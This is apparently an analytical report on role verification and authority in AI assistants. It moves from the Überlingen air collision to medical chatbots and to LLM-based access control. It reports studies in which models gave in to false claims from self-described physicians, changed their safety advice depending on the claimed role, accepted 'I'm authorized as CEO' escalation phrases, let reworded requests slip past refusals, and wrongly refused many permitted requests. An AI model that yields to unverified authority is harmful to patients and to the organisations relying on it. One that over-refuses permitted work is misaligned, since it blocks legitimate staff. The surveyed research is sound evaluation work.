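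A later Eurocontrol study by Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from the busy core of European airspace. In *What's Going On Up There?*, they report that it covered nine million flight hours and classed only 38 per cent of commands as followed. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 per cent. For the plain commands to climb or descend, FlightGlobal reports that opposite reactions reached 22 per cent and that compliance never exceeded 30 per cent.

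These figures do not show that compliance has worsened since 2015, because the two studies used different samples. The later one also counted failures that are less serious than flying the wrong way. About half of pilots, for example, did not reach the required vertical speed after a climb or descend command, even with a generous margin. Results improved markedly 12 seconds after a command, but pilots were still flying almost a third of commands incorrectly. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, notes that the research did not examine the reasons. It therefore does not show how many pilots were obeying a controller, as the Tupolev's crew did.

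Even so, the opposite manoeuvres are worrying because they can cancel the separation the other crew is trying to create. The study also found about 50 aircraft a day flying for longer than the rules allow with TCAS in a mode that gives alerts but no commands. Compliance evidently needs monitoring even when the priority rule is clear. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add compliance indicators in 2025 to a dashboard that participating airlines use.

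### Which lessons apply to machine learning

The strict rule to obey TCAS depends on its commands being few and simple, on the computers coordinating them, and on engineers being able to test its fixed rules against large numbers of simulated encounters. An LLM can produce an unlimited range of advice, and it may answer the same question differently on another day. A rule that pilots must obey an LLM even against a controller's instructions would be hard to justify on the evidence from cockpit simulators.

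Sources need to be ranked in advance in both cases. Suppose a cockpit assistant recommends diverting to one airport while the airline's dispatcher recommends another. The crew probably has minutes rather than seconds to decide, but the airline should already have settled whose recommendation the crew starts from and who makes the final decision. The dispatcher should also see the assistant's recommendation, or she may plan as if the crew has only hers. Crews also need to practise handling such disagreements. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS test but had never had to act on a TCAS command while a controller told them to do the opposite.

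### Who answered for the collision

The BFU's purpose was to prevent further accidents, and German law barred it from assigning blame. It named two immediate causes, the controllers' failure to notice the conflict in time and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS command. It also found systemic causes. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and Skyguide's management had not ensured continuous staffing at night and had for years tolerated controllers working alone.

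Three of the countries involved attached their own statements, and each directed attention away from its own side. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have followed TCAS, because the controller had told them of traffic above, and that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision. Switzerland wanted the Tupolev's descent through its assigned altitude of 35,000 feet listed as a third immediate cause. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, wanted stronger criticism of Skyguide's management and pointed to poor teamwork in the Tupolev's cockpit. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted the findings about its training and safety management.

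Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter. In September 2007, a court in Bülach convicted four of them: three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences, and the leader of the maintenance project received a suspended fine of 13,500 francs. (Press reports of the fourth sentence differ. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) adds 90 days in jail, and The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* gives a fine of only 150 francs. Swiss courts can set a fine as a number of days at a daily rate, and 90 times 150 is 13,500, so both reports probably garbled the same sentence.)

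The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had gone to rest. *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, an account of the legal process on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that one ground for acquittal was that controllers commonly worked alone in light traffic. Reuters' *Swiss convict 4 air controllers over 2002 jet crash* (2007) quotes the judge as saying that this practice "goes completely against air traffic security principles". These positions are consistent if the fault lay with the managers who allowed the practice and not with the staff who followed it.

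Prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, on the grounds that the head did not know about the conditions at the time and had no direct responsibility. An accountable manager in aviation maintenance could not rely on that reasoning.

In the civil cases, Skyguide settled with victims' families out of court. In 2006, a German court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Tupolev's airline for Skyguide's errors, because air traffic control was a state duty that Germany had not validly transferred to Switzerland. The government appealed, and the parties later settled. Spanish courts ordered American makers of the TCAS equipment to compensate some of the families.

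### Testing the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies this image to cases where people misattribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over an automated system. As EPIC, an organisation for applied ethnographers, explains it, the human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

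Skyguide's managers offered the court a defence of roughly this kind, denying guilt and blaming unprofessional conduct by the controllers, according to The Irish Times. The judge rejected the argument, holding that none of the accused could excuse themselves by saying that somebody else might have prevented the disaster. In its formal outcomes, Überlingen is mostly a counterexample, because the court convicted managers and a project leader who were not at the controls, and the Spanish rulings also found fault with the technology.

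It is an imperfect test, though. The controller had considerable control over the two aircraft, and until 103 seconds before the collision an ordinary instruction from him would have kept them properly separated. He had very little control over the staffing, the telephones or the missing visual warning, and none over TCAS. The Tupolev's crew controlled their own aircraft but not the contradictory manual, and they could not be prosecuted because they died in the collision.

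The court also never decided whether the controller was guilty. A man who had lost family members in the collision killed him at his home in February 2004, more than two years before prosecutors brought charges.

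## Medical assistants: claimed roles and verified roles

A medical chat assistant usually has only the user's word for who is asking. Anyone can type "as a physician", and some users suggest a profession by writing in clinical shorthand, but neither authenticates the user's role. By contrast, the pilots over Überlingen received conflicting orders but had no reason to doubt that the man on the radio was an air traffic controller.

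This matters because experiments published in 2026 show that not everyone gets the same answer. A model may adapt suitably to an expert, for example by giving a dose and leaving out the suggestion to see a doctor. But it may also drop a warning that the user needed, or give up a correct answer because someone claiming to be a doctor disputes it. Checking licences helps with some of these effects much more than with others.

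### The same case from a clinician and a patient

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily et al., 2026) tested 41 LLMs from eight developers on 19 short psychiatric cases. The team wrote each case in three styles: a clinician's terse chart notes, a relative's plain description, and a patient's hurried message with missing apostrophes. They paired every version with each of five questions and gave each prompt to every model three times, which produced 35,055 responses. One of the tested models, GPT-5.6 Luna, then picked out the treatments and advice in every response, including its own, and the team checked a sample by hand.

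Models advised consulting a professional in 95 per cent of responses to patients and caregivers and 66 per cent of responses to clinicians. A disclaimer that the model was not a doctor, or not qualified to advise, appeared in 14 per cent of responses to patients and caregivers and 6 per cent of those to clinicians. The gap in consultation advice varied by model. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended a consultation in 86 per cent of its responses to patients and 18 per cent of those to clinicians, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were almost the same for both groups (94 and 93 per cent).

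Much of this difference looks appropriate, since psychiatrists rarely need advice to consult a psychiatrist. But the user's role may not explain the whole gap. The chart notes named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, whereas the patients' messages named it in only seven. The other two cases were controls, a recent bereavement and a stressful period. The lack of a diagnosis is a good reason to recommend an assessment, whoever is asking. The percentages are also imprecise, because two people reading the same response agreed only 77 per cent of the time on whether it advised a consultation.

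The most striking difference concerned lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant and the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. When users asked only what the model would recommend, the drug appeared in 92 per cent of responses to clinicians, 36 per cent to caregivers and 18 per cent to patients. Twenty models never mentioned it to patients in answer to this question, yet gave it an average score of +2.2 for patients, on a scale from −3 to +3, when asked to rate a list of drugs. When patients asked specifically about medication, 79 per cent of responses included it.

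Withholding the drug's name may protect people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder. The drug carries significant risks for them, and their messages might read much like those of someone with binge-eating disorder. Withholding the name also leaves some patients unaware of a treatment they could discuss with a doctor. When models mentioned the drug, they included a dose in 70 of 240 mentions to clinicians and 4 of 265 to patients and caregivers. In most of the mentions to patients and caregivers, they referred the person to a prescriber. A patient who copies the style of a chart note might therefore get a dose and no referral.

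### Whether warnings disappear

A response can lack a referral and still include a safety warning. Flathers and colleagues found 541 responses that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for generalised anxiety. All but two included a warning about dependence, a limit on how long to take the drug or a note that it was not a first choice.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings more directly on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The team asked each model 50 harmless questions with a safety aspect, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. Each model got every question four times, once with no introduction and once each from a user claiming to be a patient, a physician and a pharmacology researcher. Before scoring any responses, the team registered a prediction that experts would get fewer warnings. They used a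 separate set of 50 medical questions to measure the length of the answers.

| Stated identity | Safety answers with a warning | Average length of medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 188 words |
| Patient | 99.2% | 259 words |
| Physician | 94.4% | 268 words |
| Researcher | 89.6% | 268 words |

Contrary to the prediction, physicians got warnings slightly more often than anonymous users, and the small drop for researchers could easily be chance. Patients got the most warnings, but their messages began "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", which suggests a reason for caution even in a question about ladders. Stating any identity also lengthened the medical answers by about 45 per cent or slightly more. The team did not score the quality of the answers, so it is unknown whether the extra words helped.

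The result offers only limited reassurance because an accurate answer about bleach and ammonia is itself a warning, so a model has little opportunity to omit it. A harder test would use a question whose answer is useful without the warning, such as the maximum dose of a common drug, and check whether a user who claims to be a physician is still told which patients should receive less.

False claims of authority can weaken some models' safeguards. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) found that professional framing made one small open model much more likely to answer risky questions about eating disorders, while another still refused most of the time.

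### Giving in to a doctor who is wrong

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how often models accept a false medical claim. They took 500 questions with verified answers from the websites of the US National Institutes of Health. For each question, an LLM wrote a plausible claim that contradicted the answer, and a licensed physician checked it. A simulated user made the claim as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson, either with the question or after the model had answered correctly. The team also varied whether the user cited invented sources and whether the model's instructions contained the verified answer. They tested all 48 combinations ten times per question on each of five open-weight models, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

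| Stated role | Model gave in when the claim came with the question | Model gave in after answering correctly | Odds ratio after answering correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% | 1 (baseline) |
| Nurse | 2.2% | 5.8% | 1.23 |
| Medical student | 3.0% | 8.2% | 2.19 |
| Physician | 2.9% | 9.0% | 2.62 |

Out of 1,000 correct answers, a false objection overturned about 90 if it came from a "physician" and about 50 if it came from a layperson. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so the raw odds that an LLM changed a correct answer were 0.0901 ÷ 0.9099, or 0.099, for a physician's objection and 0.0505 ÷ 0.9495, or 0.053, for a layperson's. The raw odds ratio is therefore about 1.9. The published ratio of 2.62 is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares roles on the same question and the same LLM, and questions differed enormously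 in how readily the LLMs changed their answers.

The models' deference did not follow a hospital's hierarchy. An experienced nurse has more standing on a ward than a medical student, but the models deferred to students almost as much as to physicians. Deference also varied widely between models. After a correct answer, GPT-OSS-120B gave in to no role more than 0.5 per cent of the time, whereas a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave in to 9.8 per cent of laypeople's challenges and 20.8 per cent of physicians'. GPT-OSS-120B also judged all the trials, including its own, though its verdicts agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 480. The experiment included no proprietary models, which may behave differently.

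Some deference to doctors would be sensible, because a real physician who disputes an answer is probably right more often than a layperson who does. Because every claim in this experiment was false, it could measure the harm from deference but not how often a doctor's objection would have corrected a mistake by the model.

Verifying the doctor's licence would not solve the problem. A real doctor can misremember a dose, and an assistant that gives in to her will not catch the mistake. Verification might even make things worse if developers told the model to treat verified users as more reliable. Giving the model good evidence helps more. Without the verified answer in their instructions, models' odds of giving in were 2.3 times as high when the false claim followed a correct answer, and 4.9 times as high when it came with the question. Models that had the verified answer still abandoned it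 in 6.3 per cent of later challenges.

### What a licence check proves

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of its chatbot for users whose profession it has verified. It is free to physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, applicants need a ChatGPT account, a National Provider Identifier (NPI) and a licence that an outside verification company can confirm. They must also declare that they are licensed clinicians and accept a services agreement. The clinician remains responsible for all care decisions.

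An NPI is the ten-digit number that identifies a provider in American health care billing. Anyone can look up a doctor's number in a public federal register, and having one does not prove that a person is licensed. Verification therefore depends mostly on the licence check. OpenAI's help page does not explain how the verification company establishes that the applicant is the person named on the licence. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that the product offers multi-factor authentication, which typically requires a second step, such as a phone code, after the password. This makes a stolen password less useful, but it does not prevent someone else from using a laptop that a clinician has left open and logged in.

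| What someone needs to know | Role typed in the chat | Licence check at sign-up | Hospital account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the user licensed? | Unproven | Yes, on the day of the check | Yes, if staff records are current |
| Who employs them now? | Unproven | No | Yes |
| What is their specialty? | Unproven | Not necessarily | Usually |
| Are they treating this patient? | Unproven | No | Only if the records system tracks it |
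| Who is at the keyboard? | Unproven | Presumably the account holder | Presumably the account holder |

A dermatologist who asks how to sedate a newborn passes the licence check as easily as a specialist in newborn care. The check establishes the user's profession, which justifies using technical language and skipping the advice to see a doctor, but it is a poor reason to assume competence in the task at hand. Licences can also lapse or be suspended, and OpenAI's instructions describe a check at sign-up but mention no later one.

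OpenAI leaves the questions about employer and patient to the hospital. It says that the customer's administrators control access by role in ChatGPT for Healthcare, its organisation-wide product. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announces a link to Epic, a widely used system for electronic patient records. The link is available only through an organisation's workspace, with single sign-on and audit logs, and not through individual clinicians' accounts. This seems the right boundary, because a licence does not give a doctor a reason to open a particular patient's record, and a hospital can check whether she has such a reason.

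TechTarget's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* notes, however, that clinicians can sign up individually even if their employer already has the organisation-wide product. The hospital's audit log presumably doesn't record what a doctor does on her own account at work, so if a patient is harmed, the hospital may not be able to find out what advice the doctor saw.

Errors about roles will also matter more as the software does more. In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced agents that can operate other healthcare software. An assistant that mistakes a user's role can mislead someone with its answer. If it can also edit medication records, the same mistake could change a patient's treatment before anyone reads the edit.

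### The FDA's intended-user test

American law on decision support also depends on the user, but in a different sense. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. A software function has to meet four conditions:

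- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

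A program that recommends an antibiotic for a particular patient may well be exempt if it is meant for doctors and shows the patient details it used, the relevant guideline and the limits of its data. If the maker offers the same program to patients, it fails the third condition and is generally a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The FDA had expected exempt software to offer more than one option, but since the January 2026 revision it intends to overlook the lack of alternatives where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise qualifies.

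The test concerns the maker's intended user, who may not be the actual user. A patient who types "as a physician" therefore does not change the product's legal status. The law doesn't require licence checks, but they are useful evidence that the maker intends the product for professionals.

Independent review is the harder condition for an LLM to meet. The clinicians' version of ChatGPT gives citations with titles, journals and dates, so a doctor can open the source, and OpenAI tells users to verify information independently "as appropriate". A doctor can use a citation to check that a source supports a sentence, but not to find out which studies the model left out or why it recommended one treatment over another for this patient. The invented antenna procedure in the Cessna study also cited its figures. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the condition because a professional with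 seconds to act has no time for review.

The trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that doctors may not review a recommendation even when they have the time and opportunity to do so. The FDA's condition is best read as a minimum requirement for the product, and it is up to the hospital to find out how doctors use that product.

### What it costs to ask for proof

Asking users to prove their role is at least better than guessing it. Flathers and colleagues point out that models already tend somewhat to give clinicians information and everyone else a referral, and that doing this deliberately requires either gated tools or inferring the user's background from the text. Inference is easy to manipulate and may be unfair. A nurse who writes informally, or in her second language, could get the simplified answer. A teenager could get the full answer by using a few medical abbreviations.

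Whether proof is worth asking for depends on what it protects. As a rough rule, it is worth asking when

*p × H > q × L*

where *p* is the chance that an unverified user should not have access, *H* is the harm they would then do or suffer, *q* is the chance that the demand blocks a legitimate user, and *L* is that user's loss. None of the studies above measured *p* or *q* for real users, so the rule can only organise the argument.

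*H* is large for patient records and prescriptions, because an impostor can invade someone's privacy or obtain dangerous drugs. It is much smaller for general medical facts, because anyone can read a drug's official label online, including the doses, and can find much of what an assistant would tell them with a web search. Hiding a dose from an unverified user therefore probably protects few people. However, an answer tailored to the user's symptoms is easier to follow than a label, so it could do more harm if it is wrong.

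Registered nurses, paramedics, dentists and medical students are not on OpenAI's list, and neither is any clinician outside the United States. Optometry Times (2026) reports plans for a pilot with verified clinicians abroad, through an organisation called the Better Evidence Network. In the meantime, these people can use the ordinary chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on a benchmark of clinical conversations in the clinicians' version and 48.1 without it. OpenAI created both the benchmark and the product, so excluded users may lose less in practice than this gap suggests.

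If the clinicians' version is more accurate, restricting it has the perverse effect of giving the better tool to the people best able to catch a mistake, while a paramedic or a worried parent gets the worse one. A reasonable defence of the restriction is that developers tested the product with experts. Before launch, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6 per cent of responses safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare, which leaves about 28 that were not. Those ratings don't establish that the same responses would be safe for a parent who has no training to notice what is missing. That is a reason to test the product with parents, but it doesn't justify giving them less accurate information indefinitely.

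The harm from a delay in verification depends mostly on when it happens. Waiting a day for a check is a minor nuisance for a pharmacist who signs up in a quiet week, but too slow to help if a patient is already at the counter. Renewals need the same care, because if accounts expire at midnight and require a new licence check, someone will eventually lose access during a night shift.

Requiring verified credentials does the most serious harm in an emergency. In a hypothetical case, a Canadian emergency doctor is on holiday at a remote lodge in Montana when a child at the next table has a severe allergic reaction. She knows the treatment but wants to confirm the adrenaline dose for a small child. She has no NPI and no American licence. Requiring both before the assistant answers would protect nobody, because a child who needs adrenaline is in more danger from delay than from a doctor without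 American credentials.

Emergency dispatchers coach callers through chest compressions without asking about their qualifications, because even clumsy compressions are better than none. A medical assistant could likewise give anyone standard emergency instructions and advice to call an ambulance, and require proof of role only for patient records and orders. But a bystander who asks how to give an injection intended for trained staff may do harm by trying, and the assistant has no good way to tell him from a doctor on holiday. Connecting both to a human dispatcher is probably safer than refusing to help or taking their word.

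### Lessons for licensed aviation staff

A doctor's licence gives a broad right to practise, so it is a reasonable basis for a medical account. An aircraft engineer's licence is a weaker basis for an equivalent product. Ewa, the engineer with the faulty weather radar, could release that aircraft only because her employer had also authorised her for the type, and a public chatbot's licence check would not confirm that authorisation. The role should come from the employer's own records, and a user should never gain any access by typing a claim such as "I'm a B1 engineer".

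Verifying roles in advance is easier in aviation than in medicine, because pilots, controllers and engineers mostly work scheduled shifts. An employer can verify them when they report for duty and keep the session open, since nobody should have to enter a password during an emergency such as an engine fire. For controllers, permission should be tied to the working position, so that it passes to the colleague who takes over the desk.

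The experiments also suggest an easy test for any assistant that answers from a manual. A tester poses as an apprentice, a licensed engineer and an anonymous user, asks the same question each time, and compares the torque values, steps and cautions in the answers. The explanation can reasonably vary with the user's experience, but the approved values and cautions should be identical. Any difference in them is a fault, even if each answer sounds suitable for its reader.

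Evaluators should test disagreement in a similar way, by having a "captain" wrongly insist that the checklist calls for a different switch and counting how often the assistant agrees. If the captain decides to depart from the checklist, the software should still display the step as printed. An assistant that defers to rank would fail much as the pilot monitoring did over Taipei, by raising a doubt and then dropping it.

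## Can a language model enforce permissions?

An employer's records can establish a user's role, but something still has to apply the rules for that role. One option is to give an LLM the role and the access policy and let it judge each request. The best newer models do this far better than 2025 models did, but most of the tests use rules that an ordinary program can apply without error.

### Three tests from 2025

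The OrgAccess benchmark gives a model an office worker's permissions and a request, and the model must choose full, partial or no access. The permissions include spending limits and regional restrictions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) notes that even strong models such as GPT-4.1 performed poorly when several rules interacted. OrgAccess uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model gives an answer when it is correct and rarely when it is not. With one permission to consider, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.72 and 0.86 on the three answers, but with five, both scored below 0.3.

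That last result is oddly low, since random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33. Either the models repeatedly made the same kind of mistake or the answer key has faults. An LLM wrote most of the requests and expected answers, although experts reviewed the hardest ones.

Klisura and colleagues ran a test with more clear-cut correct answers. They took two public collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles, whose access ranged from the whole database to a few harmless tables. The model had to write a query in SQL, the standard database language, or reply "Access Denied". The one-step design used a single model for everything, while the two-step design used one model to write the query and a second to check it against the user's permissions.

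The score here is F1 for refusals:

*F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)*

*P* is the share of refusals that were correct, and *R* is the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. These are the results without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, two steps | BIRD, one step | BIRD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.701 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
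| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.713 | 0.871 | 0.633 | 0.839 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.599 | 0.874 | 0.552 | 0.816 |

Adding a second model as a checker improved the results in every row of the table, but it did not help in every condition tested. When the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini did worse with the checker than without it on both collections. Even in its better two-step result on Spider, it failed to refuse about 14 per cent of forbidden requests. Scores also fell as policies got longer. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini with a checker scored 0.90 on short policies and 0.69 on long ones, which is discouraging for any industry with long rulebooks.

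Klisura and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, training them further on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. Mistral 7B then scored 0.933 on Spider, the collection that supplied its training examples, but only 0.663 on BIRD. The model had apparently learned something about Spider's databases as well as about permissions.

For the third test, reported in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to grant or refuse employees' requests at an invented company with 20 roles. ModernBERT Large, a text classifier much smaller than a typical LLM, was the most accurate, at 90.0 per cent. The best LLM reached 89.3 per cent on a different set of requests. Nearly all the models that only had to grant or refuse turned away close to 100 per cent of people whose role did not exist in the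 company. Almheiri and colleagues report that their better models refused, on average, about 70 per cent of employees whose role was real but insufficient.

The 90.0 per cent also leaves out some of the hardest requests. Each test set had 1,000 requests: 500 that were permitted, 300 from employees with the wrong role, 100 from outside roles and 100 with a garbled role name, such as "1..2" for "1.2". The published error rates are consistent with a calculation that covers only the first two groups. ModernBERT Large refused fewer than half of the requests with garbled role names, and its accuracy calculated over all 1,000 requests would be about 87 per cent.

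### What an average accuracy hides

Suppose a maintenance base's assistant receives 1,000 requests in a month, and 50 come from people in a similar but wrong role. One might be Frank, the B1 engineer, asking to release an avionics job that needs a B2 licence. At 70 per cent detection, the assistant refuses 35 of the 50 and answers 15. If it handles the other 950 correctly, its accuracy is

*1 − (0.05 × 0.30) = 0.985, or 98.5 per cent.*

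An assistant that approved everyone would be 95 per cent accurate. If only ten wrong-role requests arrived the next month, its accuracy would rise to 99.7 per cent, even though it had become no better at spotting them. Overall accuracy depends heavily on the number of wrong-role requests, which is unrelated to the quality of the check.

Colleagues in neighbouring roles are a greater concern here than strangers, who usually cannot log in. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), a proposal to train models to reason about permissions before they answer, calls this problem "valid but wrong permissions". Frank's credentials are real, he works in the right hangar, and he uses the right vocabulary, so his request looks normal even though his permissions do not cover it.

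A user who is refused can reword the question and try again. Klisura and colleagues point out that an LLM may answer the same question differently if the wording changes. If each new wording had an independent 30 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³). Real attempts are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but a fixed rule would refuse all three.

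Some users will claim a higher rank. Almheiri and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this" to forbidden requests. A small Llama model resisted about 70 per cent of these attempts, or 87 per cent after training on similar ones. The software had already given the model the user's real role, so the model failed because it gave weight to the user's text.

For each kind of user, an evaluation should report the share of forbidden requests the system allowed and the share of permitted requests it refused.

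### Newer models

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 scenarios with four versions each, two permitted and two forbidden. The action stays the same across versions, and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after she withdraws it. To do well, a model has to read who authorised what rather than learn that refunds are risky.

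Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies, made no mistakes on 160 of these written cases. Others did badly, including Nvidia's Nemotron, which allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions.

Jing and colleagues then tested language models on 1,215 requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two conventional programs that apply access rules. Qwen3.5-27B decided 99.1 per cent correctly. It refused ten of 767 permitted requests and approved one of 448 forbidden ones, letting a user open a top-level folder because he owned a document inside it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, so a buyer cannot assume that a cheaper model from the same family will be nearly as good.

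These results are much better than the best of 2025, but they come from different tasks, and Jing and colleagues did not test any proprietary frontier models. The improvement is also uneven. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) reports that many systems with high scores on unrestricted databases did much worse once roles limited what they could query. Open-weight models were especially prone to this.

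Jing and colleagues also found that a malfunction can make a system look safe. When they asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed written review of each request, it often returned text that the software could not read as a decision, so the software blocked the action by default. In one run, this design let through none of the 80 forbidden actions but completed only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. Requiring a fixed output format raised the number of permitted actions completed to 71, and still no forbidden actions got through. An evaluation that counted only the forbidden actions blocked would have rated the two designs equally.

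Adding a second model did not help much either. When Safeguard reviewed the requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved, it caught the one wrong approval but also refused 171 permitted requests. In a hangar or on a ward, so many false refusals would hold up legitimate work. Jing and colleagues warn that frustrated users may switch off such a check or grant wider permissions to avoid it.

### The case for an LLM as the policy engine

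A policy engine is the program that decides whether a request complies with the rules. Zisad's 2026 system, LLMAC, gives this job to an LLM. Its tests included the role and attribute rules described earlier. A script turned seven policies for a homework-marking system into 10,000 synthetic requests, each with a decision and a reason. Zisad fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a tenth of them. The model receives the user, the action, the object and their current state, and returns a decision with a short explanation. It decided 98.5 per cent of test requests correctly.

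The argument for this design is reasonable. Real policies mix roles, ownership, deadlines and past events, and many exist only as prose. An LLM could also consider evidence that is never entered in a database, such as an email in which one engineer hands a job to another. Two systems scored perfectly on Jing and colleagues' written scenarios, which suggests that good models can read such evidence reliably, at least in short, tidy cases. An LLM could also explain why it refused a request, which is more useful to an engineer than a refusal alone.

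But Zisad's script computed the correct decisions from the policies, so it was already a policy engine, and it made no mistakes on this test because its output defined the correct answers. The LLM learned to imitate it with 98.5 per cent accuracy, but used more computing power and took longer. The same objection applies to the database test and to the OpenFGA and Cedar requests, where conventional programs also supplied the reference answers. It doesn't apply to cases that no program can decide, but little of the published evidence covers those.

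The explanations are also weaker than they look. In one of LLMAC's sample refusals, the stated reason is that either the homework was already submitted or the user was not the author, so a student would not know what to fix and an auditor could not tell which rule applied. Even a clear explanation might be plausible text with little connection to how the model reached its decision.

Rules are also harder to change in a fine-tuned model than in a conventional policy engine, where an administrator can edit one line when a role gains or loses a permission. Almheiri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover roles added or changed after fine-tuning, and LLMAC, which is also fine-tuned, would probably need new training too. Zisad leaves prompt injection to future work, which is a serious omission for software that decides who gets access. In prompt injection, text supplied to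 the model contains instructions that alter its behaviour.

An LLM seems better suited to drafting the rules than to applying them. Zisad describes several projects that use LLMs to translate written policies into structured rules, and notes that their results depend on how the prompts are worded. A person can read and test a draft rule before it affects anyone, which is not possible with a live decision.

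### Keeping the rules outside the model

The alternative is to let the LLM interpret the question and write the answer while conventional software controls what it can see and do. Suppose Frank asks the maintenance assistant to find the weather radar task and close the defect:

1. A sign-on service establishes that the user is Frank and passes his staff number to the assistant. The software looks up his licence, aircraft types and shift in his employer's records. Nothing he types in the chat can change them.
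2. A fixed policy check compares his role with the type of request. Frank may ask about this aircraft, so the request goes ahead.
3. The retrieval system searches only documents that Frank may read and that apply to this aircraft. The model never receives the others, so it cannot reveal them.
4. The model finds the task and proposes to close the defect. Before the records system acts, a second check examines the exact action, the aircraft and the person. Frank's licence does not cover the job, so the software refuses the action and sends the request to Ewa, who has the right licence.

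The second check is necessary because the first applied only to a question. By the fourth step, the model has selected a specific action, which may be for the wrong aircraft or not what Frank wanted. Both checks still depend on accurate staff records.

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter version of this check in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a review of AI agents that help to run computer networks. In simplified form, the software carries out an action *a* only if

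*policy(a) = 1 and state(a) = 1 and evidence(a) = 1.*

The model can propose any action, but it cannot bypass the check, which has three terms. The first is 1 if the rules permit the action. The second is 1 if the system would still meet its safety conditions afterwards, for example that no aircraft has a release certificate while a critical task is open. The third is 1 if the information behind the proposal is consistent and comes from a known source.

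Fixed checks of the first kind are ordinary technology. OpenAI uses roles to control access to its developer platform, and the same permissions apply whether a person clicks a button on the website or a program sends the equivalent command. Permissions for an AI agent need the same consistency, because a rule enforced only in the user interface does not restrict software that sends commands directly.

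There is more disagreement about where to protect confidential text. *Permit* (2026) notes that retrieval systems often filter documents beforehand or remove sensitive details from the finished answer, and it proposes controlling the model while it generates text. Bilal and colleagues want the main controls to act before anything reaches the model, because a filter on the answer acts only after the model has processed the secret. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that restricted knowledge learned in training mixes with a model's general abilities, and nobody can cleanly separate the two. An employer should therefore keep restricted documents in a searchable store and out of the training data.

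Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar warn in *ACCESS DENIED INC* that simple filtering by clearance level can harm both performance and privacy. In maintenance, the worst case would be a missing caution. If Frank is allowed to read a task but its caution is in a document restricted to another department, the assistant will give him an answer that looks complete but omits the caution. The employer can reduce this risk by setting permissions for whole tasks, including their cautions, and by having the software notify Frank when it has withheld something.

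### Acting on someone else's authority

An AI agent needs an account to operate other software, and Jing and colleagues observe that agents often hold broad credentials. Suppose the maintenance assistant's account can edit the records of every aircraft in the fleet. Dev, the unlicensed mechanic, asks it to close the radar defect. The records system checks that the assistant's account has permission and closes the defect, and the log names the assistant.

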